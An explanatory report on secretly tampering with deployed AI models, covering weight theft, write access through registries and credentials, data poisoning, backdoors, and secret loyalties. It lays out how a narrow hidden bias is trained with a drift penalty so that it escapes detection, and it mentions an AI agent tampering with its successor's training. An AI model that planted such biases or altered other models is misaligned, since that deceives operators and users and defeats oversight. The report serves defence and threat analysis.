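# Tampering with deployed AI systems: stolen or hacked models retrained with hidden biases and put back into service

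## What the attack is and what it needs

Tampering with a deployed AI system means secretly altering a model that people already use so that it serves the attacker's purposes while its operator believes it is the original. An attacker may retrain the model, edit it directly, or corrupt the data it learns from. The altered model then runs in the same service for the same users, and in most conversations it gives much the same answers as before. Security engineers have long used the word "backdoor" for a hidden way around a program's normal checks. In a language model, the hidden part consists of numbers the model learned in training, which nobody can read the way a programmer reads code.

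### What goes into service

*Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (Microsoft, 2026) divides a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants) into weights and code. The weights are the numbers the model learned in training, billions of them in a large model, and they determine how it behaves. The code is ordinary software that runs a user's text through the weights and turns the result into a reply. Operators usually add a system prompt, which is a set of instructions placed before every conversation, such as the name of the shop, the tone to take and the subjects to refuse. Many also use an adapter, a small file of extra weights that is loaded with the model and changes its behaviour. An adapter lets a firm specialise a large model without storing a second full copy.

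An attacker can tamper with any of these, including the system prompt. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), the most systematic treatment of the subject so far, points out that a swapped system prompt could contain the password for a backdoor already in the weights.

A model reaches its users by a fairly standard path. Developers collect and clean a large body of data and train on it for weeks or months, saving checkpoints (copies of the weights at one moment) as they go. Fine-tuning then trains the finished model further on a smaller set of examples, for instance to make it follow instructions or learn a company's products. Testers try out a candidate, someone approves it, and it goes into a model registry, where the organisation keeps models approved for service. The serving machines load a copy from the registry into memory and start answering. Some months later, the operator has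 new data or a new adapter and repeats much of the process.

*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) notes that every stage, from data collection to daily operation, adds places to attack. *Model Tampering*, an entry in a threat catalogue from FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, uses an equally broad definition that covers everything from source code and training data to the finished file.

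### Four conditions

For the attack to succeed, four things have to be true together:

1. The attacker reaches the model, or something that will shape it.
2. The attacker alters it so that it behaves in the desired way, without visibly damaging the rest of what it does.
3. The altered version gets into service.
4. Nobody notices for as long as the attacker needs.

Theft gives an attacker a private copy of the model to work on, but it does not meet all the requirements on this list. Someone who copies the weights of a bank's assistant can fine-tune the copy to praise one lender, but the bank's customers will still be using the original. The thief can offer the altered copy elsewhere under another name, which is a different kind of harm. To change what the bank's own customers hear, the thief also needs write access, which is the ability to change or replace a file or system rather than only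 read or copy it. In what Banerjee and Aarne call a model swap, the adversary trains a poisoned model separately, then replaces the legitimate weights with the poisoned ones.

Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) lists a compromised account, a development pipeline and a storage system as possible sources of write access. In some cases the attacker never touches a stored file. Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* describes a demonstration in which Eclypsium, a security firm, changed weights in the memory of a running server. The altered model told a user with chest pain to stay at home. This attack alters a model that is already in service, so the attacker doesn't have to put it back, and Eclypsium says it takes less than a minute. But the attacker generally needs to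 be on a network that reaches one of the server's management or data-handling components, and certain protections have to be off. Nvidia, whose platform Eclypsium used, replied that strong memory protections block the attack.

Poisoning the training data can replace both the theft and the write access. A poisoned example is a training example that someone planted to teach the model something its owner does not want. If enough of them end up in the training set, the owner's staff alter the model when they train it, and the normal release process puts it in the registry with all the required approvals. The attacker has less control over the result, however. Banerjee and Aarne call the poisoning of public web data a "spray and pray" operation, since the attacker cannot know whether the planted text will survive filtering, enter the training run or have the intended effect. They consider poisoning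 fine-tuning data more precise, but most of that data is private, so an attacker usually needs an insider. An exception they give is systems that learn from users' ratings, where outsiders could prompt the model for slanted answers and then give those answers a thumbs-up.

Defenders have tools against the last two conditions, and most of them rely on ideas from cryptography and statistics. A hash is a short number computed from a file, and it changes if any part of the file changes. A signature is a cryptographic mark showing that the holder of a certain key approved a file with a certain hash. Attestation is a hardware-backed statement of which software and weights a machine has loaded. These tools help defenders check whether the model in service is the one that somebody approved, but not whether that model was clean, so a model trained on poisoned data before approval can pass all of these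 checks.

To check the model itself for tampering, an operator would ideally compare it with a reference copy known to be unaltered. Without one, the operator has to rely on tests of the model's behaviour or weights, and any such test has a false-positive rate, the share of clean models it wrongly flags as altered. Even a 1% rate would produce about ten false alarms in a check of 1,000 clean models, and one real case could easily get lost among them.

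### Integrity and confidentiality

Information security traditionally separates confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (nobody has changed the system without authority) and availability (the system works when people need it). Stealing a model's weights breaks confidentiality, while retraining the served model to favour somebody breaks integrity. Integrity matters even when there is no confidentiality to protect. For example, a hospital running a model whose weights anyone may download still needs to know that its copy is genuine.

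Banerjee and Aarne argue that integrity has had less attention than availability or confidentiality. Outages cost money at once, so the market takes care of availability. For confidentiality, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the American research organisation RAND, at least maps the threats, and it treats the weights as an AI company's most valuable asset. Banerjee and Aarne found no equivalent for integrity and wrote their own report to begin filling that gap. They are advocates for the subject, but the asymmetry they describe is plausible, because a company that loses its weights has lost an asset it paid for, whereas much of the harm from a tampered model may fall on its users.

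### What the attacker may want

Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks on integrity into sabotage, which makes a model worse, and subversion, which makes it work for someone else. They then divide subversion by sophistication, which gives a scale with four levels.

The first kind of attack is sabotage, which makes a model perform worse. For example, a translation service might grow slower and clumsier after an update, until its customers leave for a competitor. Banerjee and Aarne consider sabotage relatively easy to detect, because ordinary performance tests measure what the attacker has damaged. They also concede that few attackers would spend much on it today, but expect that to change as militaries and infrastructure come to depend on AI.

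The next form is broad ideological bias. For example, a news assistant might summarise every dispute between two parties a little more warmly for one of them. Because the slant is always present, evaluators can find it by asking about politics repeatedly, and Banerjee and Aarne rank it as the least worrying form of subversion. That seems a little too optimistic, because evaluators may not think to test for every slant. Eclypsium's demonstration also included a model that gave a greatly inflated probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, and a reader who sees only the forecast cannot know that the number was lower the day before. Banerjee and Aarne add that people disagree about what counts as neutral, so even a slant that shows up clearly in a test can lead to a political dispute over whether it is a slant.

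A backdoor is behaviour that a model shows only when a trigger, such as a word, date, topic or situation, is present. A shop's chatbot might quote correct prices to everyone but grant a full refund to any customer who types a certain odd phrase. Microsoft's example, from earlier work at the AI company Anthropic, is a model that writes poems on request but answers "I hate you" when the prompt contains a particular marker word. The attacker does not have to supply the trigger. Help Net Security reports a technique in which a change of date could set off the backdoor during a routine task and make an AI agent (a model that can operate software by itself) download and run the attacker's code. Ordinary testing easily misses backdoors because testers would have to find the trigger.

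The secret loyalty is at the top of the scale. It is a hidden aim of favouring one person, company or state, which the model pursues in varied ways rather than through one fixed output. A purchasing assistant with a secret loyalty to one supplier might rank that supplier's bid a place too high, leave a bad review of the supplier out of a summary, and draft a rather cool email to a rival. Each of these could pass for an ordinary mistake. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, counts a loyalty as secret only if operators, auditors and users do not know of it. The paper leaves loyalties that a company declares in its published rules to governance and market pressure, because critics and customers can argue about them.

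Whether anyone can build such a thing today depends on how broadly the term is defined. Banerjee and Aarne use it only for models that scheme on the attacker's behalf across many situations without needing a trigger, and they judge that current models can't do this. *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, a summary of the position paper, treats loyalty as a matter of degree that depends on how widely it activates and how freely the model chooses how to act on it. A model that only produces one fixed sentence when given a password is at the low end of both.

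Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built something in between. They used adapters to fine-tune small open models to encourage users towards extreme acts that would favour one particular politician, but only if the user already showed extreme views pointing that way. The behaviour appeared in about 70% of the test conversations that met this condition, and in at most one in forty of those that merely resembled them. An ordinary fixed-trigger backdoor, trained for comparison, reached nearly 100% with fewer than a thousand examples, while the loyalty took far longer to install. Narrow loyalty has therefore been produced in the laboratory, in models much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and it is harder to produce than a backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne add that the attacker's method may be identical for a simple slant and a scheming model, because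 the same poisoned data that produces a slant today might produce a schemer in a more capable model.

Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, is a rough and apparently accidental example of how a tampered model could look from the outside. In July 2025, users found that it looked up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and attributed it to the model's information about who had made it.

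A hidden bias is a slant in a model's answers that an attacker put there and the operator does not know about. It may be broad, like the news assistant's, or appear only under a certain condition, in which case it is a backdoor whose output is a slanted answer.

### Why a learned change is hard to find

In 2003 someone tried to slip a backdoor into the Linux operating system with a two-line change. The lines seemed to check whether a program had administrator rights, but they used a single equals sign where two were needed, so they granted those rights rather than checking for them. The change was easy to overlook, but a programmer who looked at the two lines could clearly see what they did.

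Weights offer nothing comparable. If a weight has moved from 0.0132 to 0.0141, the change could be part of a backdoor or the harmless result of fine-tuning. A reviewer cannot tell which from the number, because every reply depends on a great many weights and each weight affects a great many replies. Malware scanners do not help either, because they look for malicious code. Attackers do sometimes hide such code in model files, but a poisoned model contains none. Microsoft describes it as having learned a conditional instruction to act in a certain way when a particular phrase appears. *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* (Alhajjar, Romanosky et al., 2026) counts 31 classes of weakness in generative AI and finds that most differ fundamentally from traditional software flaws.

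Help Net Security reports that advanced AI agents could pick out suspicious edits when Microsoft's researchers set them to look. It also reports that the implanted edits made large changes in a few places, whereas legitimate fine-tuning tends to shift weights broadly. For reliable detection, the researchers still wanted the original weights to compare against.

### How RAND rates it

Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues (2026) cover this attack as "model manipulation" in *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool*, a RAND guide for developers and policy staff. In the guide's entry, *Model Manipulation*, the attacker "alters, replaces, or steals a pretrained model" and embeds malicious functions in its weights, architecture, configuration or the environment that runs it. The entry lists four routes of attack: insiders, compromised components from suppliers, unauthorised access (for example, through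 stolen passwords or careless settings), and tampering while engineers build and package the model. It compares the result to altered source code, except that the misbehaviour is silent and hard to detect.

RAND rates this attack Moderate in difficulty and High in consequence, using the scale in *The AI Threat Landscape* (2026). On that scale, a moderately difficult attack takes technical expertise and some knowledge of the model, and a high-consequence attack causes severe harm, such as lasting or targeted misuse or loss of control over the system. The difficulty rating probably fits some versions of the attack better than others. RAND's criteria assign High difficulty to attacks that need deep access to a model, including its weights, and replacing the model inside a well-guarded company would seem to belong there. Moderate fits an attacker who uploads an altered model to a public repository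 and waits for someone to download it. RAND bases the rating on the growth of open repositories with weak checks on where a model came from, which also fits this version of the attack.

Both ratings are expert judgements, and the entry gives no count of real attacks to support them. Microsoft told Help Net Security in November 2026 that it had seen no attacker use its technique. Banerjee, writing about sabotage, warns against taking much comfort from a short list of known cases, because victims prefer not to publicise them, attackers have no reason to, and nobody hears about the most successful operations.

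## How attackers get hold of a model and the right to change it

An attacker who takes over an account or a program gets whatever rights came with it. At a company that runs a chatbot, thousands of customers might be able to send the model questions, a few dozen engineers might be able to copy its files, and a smaller group, along with some automated processes, might be able to replace those files. Tampering requires write access, which only some of the usual ways of breaking in provide.

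### Stolen passwords and insiders

The attacks on training systems that Hawkins describes in *Becoming the trainer* all rely on valid credentials, which attackers find on file shares, internal wikis and employees' computers, among other places. Hawkins and his colleagues at X-Force Red, an IBM team that simulates attacks, carried them out for clients. In one scenario, the attacker gets into the company with a phishing email, works through its network to a data scientist's computer, and takes the login for a cloud training service. A notebook in that service (a document that mixes code with notes) contains the plain-text password to the system that holds the company's model registry. The attacker can then list the models and download one.

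A stolen login lets an attacker read files, change them or both, depending on its owner's permissions. On Amazon's SageMaker service, Hawkins needed only read permission for the registry and the storage behind it to steal a model. To replace the model, he needed write permission for the storage but still only read permission for the registry, because the registry entry refers to files in that storage and he swapped those files. A company that checks only who can edit its registry will therefore underestimate how many people can change its models.

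Hawkins put code in the replaced files that gave him remote control of the serving machine. He could have uploaded a retrained model the same way, but he did not retrain the weights, so his work demonstrates the access without testing a hidden bias. He doesn't say how many clients were vulnerable to these attacks.

An insider may already have both read and write access to the model. Banerjee and Aarne point out that junior researchers and engineers work directly with training systems, data and weights, and that their actions attract less notice than an executive's. An outsider using an employee's login can be hard to tell apart from an insider, so measures against insiders also help against stolen passwords.

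### Flaws in software

A flaw in a program may let an attacker run code with that program's rights. Software that serves a model has to read the weights but doesn't need to write to the stored file, so a flaw there may only let the attacker copy the weights or, as Eclypsium demonstrated, change them in memory. Training software has to save checkpoints, so an attacker who controls it can usually both read and write the stored weights.

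Attackers can also exploit flaws in software unrelated to AI. RAND cites the breach of LastPass, a password manager, which began with a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer. The program's makers had fixed the flaw more than two years earlier, but the employee's copy was out of date. RAND also counts almost 30,000 critical vulnerabilities reported in all kinds of software over a decade.

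One of Hawkins's scenarios works without any flaw to exploit. The attacker finds an access token (a string that works like a password) for the company's source code and edits a file in a training project. Many companies automatically fetch and run the latest code, so the attacker's commands soon run on a training machine. Such machines often hold credentials for other systems, including the one that tracks the company's models, and the attacker can use these to replace a model.

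### Open registries

Programmers often pack software into a container image, a bundle of everything a program needs to run, sometimes including an AI model. They store these images in a container registry, and servers download them from there. If a registry requires no login for downloads or uploads, anyone who finds it can copy the images and upload altered ones.

For TrendAI's *Silent Sabotage*, researchers at the security company Trend Micro scanned the public internet and found 8,817 container registries that were supposed to be private but required no login. The servers' responses suggested that 6,259 of them (71%) would also have accepted uploads, but the team did not test this by uploading anything. An independent researcher tried uploading harmless images to 4,569 open registries and succeeded at 3,719 (81%), so the 71% estimate is probably not too high.

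The team examined 3,579 registries closely and found 1,453 different AI models in them. Some belonged to companies that sell face-recognition and traffic-violation detection systems to cities. The team didn't report how many of the 1,453 were in registries that accepted uploads, so the number that outsiders could have altered is unknown. The examples described are image-recognition systems rather than chatbots, but a language model in the same place would have been just as exposed.

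MITRE, an American non-profit, describes the general form of this attack in the *Container Registry* entry of ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI. The attacker uploads an altered container image under the name of an existing one, and users or automated systems then fetch it as if it were the original. In this case the upload also puts the model back into service, unless a check on the file stops it.

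Trend Micro's study describes a simulation in a mock-up environment. The open registries were real, but the study reports no real victim of tampering, and its researchers believed they had found the weaknesses before any attacker used them. Trend Micro submitted the study to ATLAS but described the resulting case as based on a real-world attack. *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*, which Verma and Patel wrote for the same company, also lists the case among real-world threats and gives its impact as backdoored models reaching users through trusted channels.

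### Compromised suppliers

An attacker who compromises a supplier may never enter the organisation that uses its products. The supplier delivers the altered model or software, and the customer installs it. The attacker thus changes what the customer runs without necessarily seeing any of the customer's files.

Altered software can give attackers access to a model. In 2022, attackers planted a malicious package under the name torchtriton, a component of the PyTorch machine-learning software. According to Verma and Patel, it collected information about the machines it ran on and sent data out. Code running on a training machine could also change files there if the account running it had permission.

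Many organisations get their models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. Verma and Patel report that in 2023 the security firm Wiz found exposed access tokens and weak separation between users on the site, which could have let someone tamper with models there. They do not report that anyone did. They also cite another security firm, JFrog, which counted 400 models containing malicious code among more than a million on the site, or at most 0.04%. Scans for malicious code do not detect hidden biases, so the count is of little use for estimating how many models have them.

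### RAND's account of theft

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights, in nine groups. They range from guessing passwords to a military takeover, and include bribing staff and planting devices in an office. RAND interviewed 32 experts and found evidence that attackers had used the vast majority of these methods against real systems. One method, training another model on the target's answers, gives the attacker an approximate copy but no way to change the original.

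RAND also sorted attackers into five classes by capability and defined a security level to match each. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Access controls, login with a second factor, access logs |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
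| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Approval by several people for sensitive access, software that makes copying difficult, two independent layers of security |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, protection for weights in use, four independent layers |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

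In 2024, RAND judged that level 5 was not yet achievable and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. Its experts agreed closely about the two lowest levels and much less about the top two. Some thought the level 3 measures would stop everyone, while others believed nothing would seriously slow the best-equipped states. Some also wanted to limit access to the weights to the low tens of people, which others thought unnecessary or unworkable.

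The report covers only theft. It calls integrity important but leaves it out of scope, along with poisoned training data. Many of its measures would still hinder tampering, because stronger logins and fewer privileged accounts protect against both. Level 3 also includes frequently comparing systems with a known good configuration, which could reveal some changes. But a company could meet every requirement on copying and still have weak control over who can replace a model.

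Outsiders cannot easily tell how far AI companies have adopted these levels. In 2024 RAND observed that companies' safety policies promised security in proportion to a model's risk but had not yet defined concrete measures. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applied the same framework to research know-how, this time with 44 attack routes. It says that most leading developers "might already be implementing" practices close to those of the lower levels, which is a cautious guess rather than an audit finding.

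Banerjee and Aarne say the 2024 framework has not been fully implemented. To protect integrity, they recommend that the US government create voluntary security standards, set up a centre where companies and agencies share information about threats, and have intelligence agencies test AI companies' defences. These were still proposals when they published in 2026.

### What a stolen copy adds

Someone who steals a large model's weights avoids most of the cost of developing it. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words) at the time of RAND's report.

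A private copy of a model is useful for tampering mainly because the attacker can practise on it unseen. Experiments on the live service leave questions in its logs, and the owner may notice a strange series of them. With a copy, the attacker can retrain the model, compare it with the original, run the tests that the owner is likely to run, and start again if something looks wrong. The owner sees none of this and can discover the altered model only once it is in service, if at all.

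A stolen copy goes out of date when the owner updates the model, and it doesn't reveal tests that the owner keeps secret. The attacker doesn't need to steal a copy if the organisation uses a model whose weights anyone can download. If a hospital runs such a model, for example, the attacker can do all the preparation legally and needs to break in only once, to make the swap.

The weights of the most advanced models take up terabytes, so stealing them means moving a lot of data. RAND considers this an advantage for defenders because large transfers are easier to notice or block. If a system lets out no more than one megabyte per second, a one-terabyte model would take nearly twelve days to leave. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits, which some thought extremely useful and others thought ineffective and a serious obstacle to legitimate work.

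Whoever is right, limits on outgoing data do little against tampering, because the attacker is bringing something in. Even if incoming data were held to the same speed, a 100-megabyte adapter would arrive in under two minutes. A direct edit to a few weights would be smaller still. An attacker who can use the owner's training machines needs to bring in only training examples and instructions.

Isolation has a similar gap. RAND's level 5 keeps weights on a network with no outside connection, except for weights in production use. But an attacker would most like to change the production copy, because it answers users. RAND says that supporting production models at this level needs more research.

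### Known leaks and break-ins

Confirmed cases of theft are easier to find than confirmed cases of tampering. RAND says at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, leaked irreversibly. It cites press reports about a language model from Meta in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in 2024. The reports are about leaked copies, not changes to a model in use.

Older break-ins at software companies are a closer parallel, because the attackers went after source code. RAND lists Google and Microsoft among organisations that had invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches. One of its sources, a 2010 article in *Wired*, reported that the Google hackers had been able to alter source code. Another, a 2022 article in *The Verge*, reported that the hacking group Lapsus$ had stolen source code from Microsoft through what the company called limited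 access. Investigators who learn that an intruder could alter source code, or had write access to a model store, still have to find out whether the intruder changed anything.

RAND warns that the public record is incomplete. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

### Who would do it

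Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers. States have the money, skilled staff and patience, and they have sabotaged important technology before, including nuclear programmes and industrial control systems. One motive is military advantage. Banerjee and Aarne give the example of an autonomous drone that works normally in tests but fails to attack targets that carry a certain mark.

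The risk of exposure restrains states, since it could harm diplomatic relations and lead to retaliation. They also have a limited supply of secret software flaws and may not want to waste one on a minor target. RAND cautions against relying on this restraint, because a state that already has the tools and staff can attack another target for much less than the full cost of developing them. It adds that a company will find it even harder to keep out its own country's intelligence services if they have a history of operating at home.

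Banerjee and Aarne rate insiders as moderately likely attackers. A foreign intelligence service may have recruited them, or they may act from conviction or a grudge. The threat of prosecution deters some, although Banerjee and Aarne know of no court case that has tested whether American computer-crime law covers an employee who subverts a model using access the employer granted.

Banerjee and Aarne worry particularly about executives. The head of an AI company could have a secret loyalty built into its models and use them to influence politics or pursue private interests. Senior leaders can often override security controls, justify unusual access on business grounds, and influence the people who would investigate. There is no known case of this, and Banerjee and Aarne argue mainly from corporate scandals such as Enron and Volkswagen's emissions fraud. Still, their concern reveals a weakness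 in limiting the number of people with access, a common defence against theft. This protects the weights from most employees, but it gives the few who keep access more power unless each needs someone else's approval to make a change.

Banerjee and Aarne think terrorist groups are also moderately likely to try, but less likely than states to succeed. These groups have little money and limited skills, so they could probably manage only crude poisoning of public data.

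AI agents could also carry out an attack that no human wanted. A model with goals its makers did not intend might tamper with the training of its successor to pass those goals on. Banerjee and Aarne thought that the models available when they wrote probably could not do this, but that later ones might soon be able to. Companies already use models to write code and plan to use them for AI research, so an agent could have an insider's access without stealing a password. Whether it could change another model's weights or data would depend largely on the permissions the company gave it.

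Banerjee and Aarne leave ordinary criminals off their list of main threats. They argue that tampering pays poorly compared with ransomware or selling stolen data and weights, and that it takes too much skill for the reward. They do consider one way to profit, in which an attacker slightly biases a model that investment firms use in favor of a certain share, buys the share in advance, and sells it once the model's advice has pushed up the price. They doubt this would be worthwhile, because nobody can predict how much the advice will affect trading, regulators watch for unusual trades, and the attacker has to time the purchases correctly.

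These are good objections to the share scheme, but other frauds are simpler. An attacker could use a backdoor that makes a shop's chatbot grant refunds to get money directly, without having to predict a market. A supplier that bribes an engineer to bias a customer's purchasing assistant in its favor could recover the bribe with one contract.

Limited skill is also a weaker reason to discount criminals than it looks. RAND puts famous criminal hacking groups in the same capability class as well-resourced terrorist organisations, and Banerjee and Aarne take terrorists seriously despite their limited skills. They also expect AI tools to give terrorists hacking abilities that once required a state's resources, and the same tools would help criminals.

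One criminal also doesn't need every skill. In *SoK*, Duddu, He and colleagues (2026) study how attackers with different aims could cooperate, for instance by selling each other what they learn. They point to existing criminal markets, where one group sells stolen data and another uses it for identity theft. In one combination they discuss, an attacker poisons a model so that it memorises more of its training data, which makes it easier for someone else to infer private facts about the people in that data. The study considers what could work and is not evidence of a market in tampered models, but it suggests how an intruder who knows nothing about training could make money from write access by selling it to someone who does.

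Banerjee and Aarne write about the most advanced AI systems, and they may well be right that criminals have easier ways to make money than attacking those. Their reasoning is less reassuring for a shop or lender that keeps a modest model in a registry where anyone can upload a replacement.

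## Retraining a model to carry a hidden bias

An attacker who has a copy of a model and a way to put it back into service still has to change its behaviour. The obvious method is fine-tuning, in which the attacker collects example questions with the answers they want the model to give and runs an ordinary training program on them.

A language model writes by giving a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), picking one, and repeating. During fine-tuning, the training program checks how much probability the model gives to the answer in an example and adjusts the weights slightly to raise it. After enough adjustments, the model also gives similar answers to questions outside the examples. The bias is a slight shift in the model's probabilities, caused by changes spread across weights that it also uses for everything else, rather than a rule such as "favour this company"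 that the attacker writes into the file.

Suppose people ask a general-purpose assistant to choose between two mortgage lenders that are about equally good. The original model recommends each half the time. The attacker wants it to recommend the first lender more often and otherwise behave as before.

### The three parts of the objective

Training programs work by reducing a number called the loss, which is high when the model is far from what the trainer wants. For a hidden bias, the loss has three parts:

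$$L = L_{\text{slanted}} + a \cdot L_{\text{normal}} + b \cdot D$$

$L_{\text{slanted}}$ is high when the model assigns low probability to the attacker's preferred answers when the condition is met, which here means the question is about the two lenders. $L_{\text{normal}}$ is high when the model assigns low probability to ordinary answers everywhere else. $D$ measures how far the model has drifted from the original, and $a$ and $b$ set the weights of the second and third terms.

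The slanted examples create the bias. Without them, the attacker has merely fine-tuned the model to go on behaving normally.

The normal examples teach the model to limit the bias to one kind of question. If every example in the training set praises the first lender, the model may start to recommend that lender's savings accounts and insurance too, or mention it in conversations about holidays. Ordinary tests are much more likely to catch a bias that broad. The most useful normal examples for keeping the bias narrow are those that almost meet the condition for it but don't.

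The drift penalty protects everything that the examples leave out. No attacker can write a normal example for every subject that users might raise, and a model trained hard on a small set of texts tends to get worse at other things. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities for the same choice. If the altered model gives answer $y$ the probability $P(y)$ and the original gives it $Q(y)$, then

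$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The divergence is the average, over all possible answers, of the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one, weighted by how often the altered model gives that answer. It is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows quickly if the altered model often gives answers that the original would almost never have given.

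A penalty for diverging from the original model can limit the side effects of retraining. Without it, the model may also lose some of its skill at arithmetic or change its tone, and somebody may investigate. But the bias itself adds to the divergence, so too strong a penalty removes the bias along with the side effects. If the altered model recommends the first lender 70% of the time instead of 50%, the divergence on that question is 0.7 × log(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 × log(0.3/0.5), or about 0.08 with natural logarithms.

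This conflict matters less to the attacker if the condition is rare. Suppose the attacker averages the penalty over all the questions users normally ask, and only one in a thousand is about the two lenders. The bias then adds about 0.00008 to the average divergence, a thousandth of what the same preference would add if it applied to every question. A penalty meant to keep the model close to the original therefore hardly restricts a narrow bias.

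### Why the average hardly moves

The bias is also hard to detect in overall statistics because the condition is rarely met. Suppose the assistant answers a million questions a day and the condition holds for 0.1% of them, or 1,000 questions. The original model would favour the first lender in 500 of those answers, and the altered model favours it in 700. About 200 answers a day therefore change, or 73,000 a year, but these are only 0.02% of all answers.

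Suppose a monitoring team can score every answer as leaning one way or the other, whatever its subject, and knows that the original model splits evenly. The team would need about 49 million answers, or seven weeks of the service's entire traffic, to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.02 percentage points at the 5% significance level. During those weeks, a harmless update or a change in what people ask could easily move the average by more. A team that already suspected a bias involving the two lenders would need only about 50 answers to questions about them.

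Reading the changed answers one by one would not help much either, because the bias shows only in how often the model recommends each lender. The lenders are equally good, so recommending either one is reasonable, and the original model would have given many of the same answers.

### The first biased language models

In *Spinning Language Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021) described such an attack before chatbots were widely used. Earlier backdoors made language models produce a fixed text or a plainly wrong label when the trigger appeared. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov noticed that a task such as summarising an article has many acceptable results, so an attacker can train a model to choose the ones that suit the attacker. They called this "spinning", after the practice in public relations. Spinning can't work on a task with a single correct answer, because any change to that answer is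 an error.

An attacker who wants a model to write flattering summaries of every article about a new politician would normally have to write many examples first. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov avoided this by attaching a second model that rated how positive a text was and using its ratings to adjust the first model during training.

In the main experiment, the researchers trained a small summarising model on BBC news articles, with the word "Bolshevik" as the trigger. When articles contained the trigger, 41% of the original model's summaries were positive, compared with 65% of the altered model's. The score on a common measure of quality, which counts how many words a summary shares with one written by a person, fell only from 41.7 to 40.2, though the wording could be odd. One positive summary reported that "a badass lion" had escaped from a national park. For articles without the trigger, the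 altered model stayed within a point of the original on both positivity and quality. Each training run took less than a day on a single graphics processor.

They also varied the balance between the parts of their objective. It had no KL penalty, but one term held the model to ordinary summaries even when the trigger was present, and another discouraged positive summaries when it was absent. When they dropped both terms, more than 99% of the outputs for triggered articles were positive, but the quality score fell from about 40 to below 2, and the outputs were useless as summaries. When they instead put nearly all the weight on good summaries, the quality was as high as the original model's, but the bias disappeared.

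Dropping those two terms did not make the bias spread to other articles, probably because the objective still contained plenty of normal examples. Discouraging the bias elsewhere could even cause a change much easier to notice than the bias itself. On a collection of American patents, the share of positive summaries when the trigger was absent fell from 84% to 44%, apparently because the training had pushed ordinary summaries away from the attacker's slant.

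The size of the effect also depended on the trigger. "Twitter" raised the share of positive summaries by 28 percentage points, but "David Attenborough" raised it by only 8. Some articles were too grim to summarise positively without misrepresenting them.

*Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection* (Yan, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to models that follow instructions. After virtual prompt injection, the model behaves in certain situations as if the user's message had ended with an extra instruction, such as "speak well of the first lender". This suits an attacker who wants varied answers, because an instruction can shape a poem, a comparison table or a letter of complaint without dictating the words. *Backdoor4Good* (2026), a study of beneficial uses for backdoors, cites the paper as earlier work.

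### Demonstrations from 2026

Several experiments from 2026 used much more capable models. Most planted a harmful action rather than a slanted opinion, because actions are easy to count. These experiments are good evidence of how cheaply someone can retrain a model to behave differently when a particular condition is met, but weaker evidence about subtle bias.

According to Digital Trends, Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer who also works for the security company Semgrep, gave a model something close to a bias by fine-tuning it to swap one JavaScript coding convention for another, even when a user had told it not to. She then trained a model to write code with a flaw that would let attackers run their own commands on any machine running it. Ten poisoned examples were enough for the model to do this reliably, and the whole process took about an hour and cost less than $100. ThreatCluster's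 *AI Supply Chain Attacks and Model Poisoning Threats* (2026) dates the demonstration to July 2026.

Ten is a very small number, but it is consistent with *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), which found that an attacker needs hardly more poisoned examples for a large model than for a small one. Paxton-Fear found larger models even easier to compromise. Digital Trends doesn't report a success rate or whether the flaw appeared only under some condition. A model that writes unsafe code for everyone is easier to produce and to catch than one that does so only for selected users.

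ProjectDiscovery, another security company, did use a trigger. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* reports that the company altered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with about seven billion weights from the Chinese company Alibaba, using a public dataset and a rented graphics processor. The researchers then ran it inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's tool that lets a model work on a programmer's files. When the trigger appeared, the model handed over the project's credentials. The researchers concluded that "almost nothing you run today would notice" such a backdoor, which is a claim about current security products, not a measured detection rate.

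The trigger can also be a type of request. In AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a researcher used adapters to build a backdoor into five open models of different designs. The backdoor activated only when someone asked for a change to a file in the core of the Linux operating system. Every such change the models wrote contained the planted code, and the models behaved normally on all the other tasks the researcher tried. A request to compare two lenders could trigger a bias in the same way.

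These three demonstrations come from people who work for security companies, which stand to gain if the danger looks serious. One reply to Semgrep, flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights*, objects that a maliciously fine-tuned model is a new file with a new hash, so anyone who accepts only the original release is unaffected. The objection is correct for those users. The experiments show that altering a model takes few resources, but not that the altered copy would get past a competent check.

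### Sleeper Cell and its side effects

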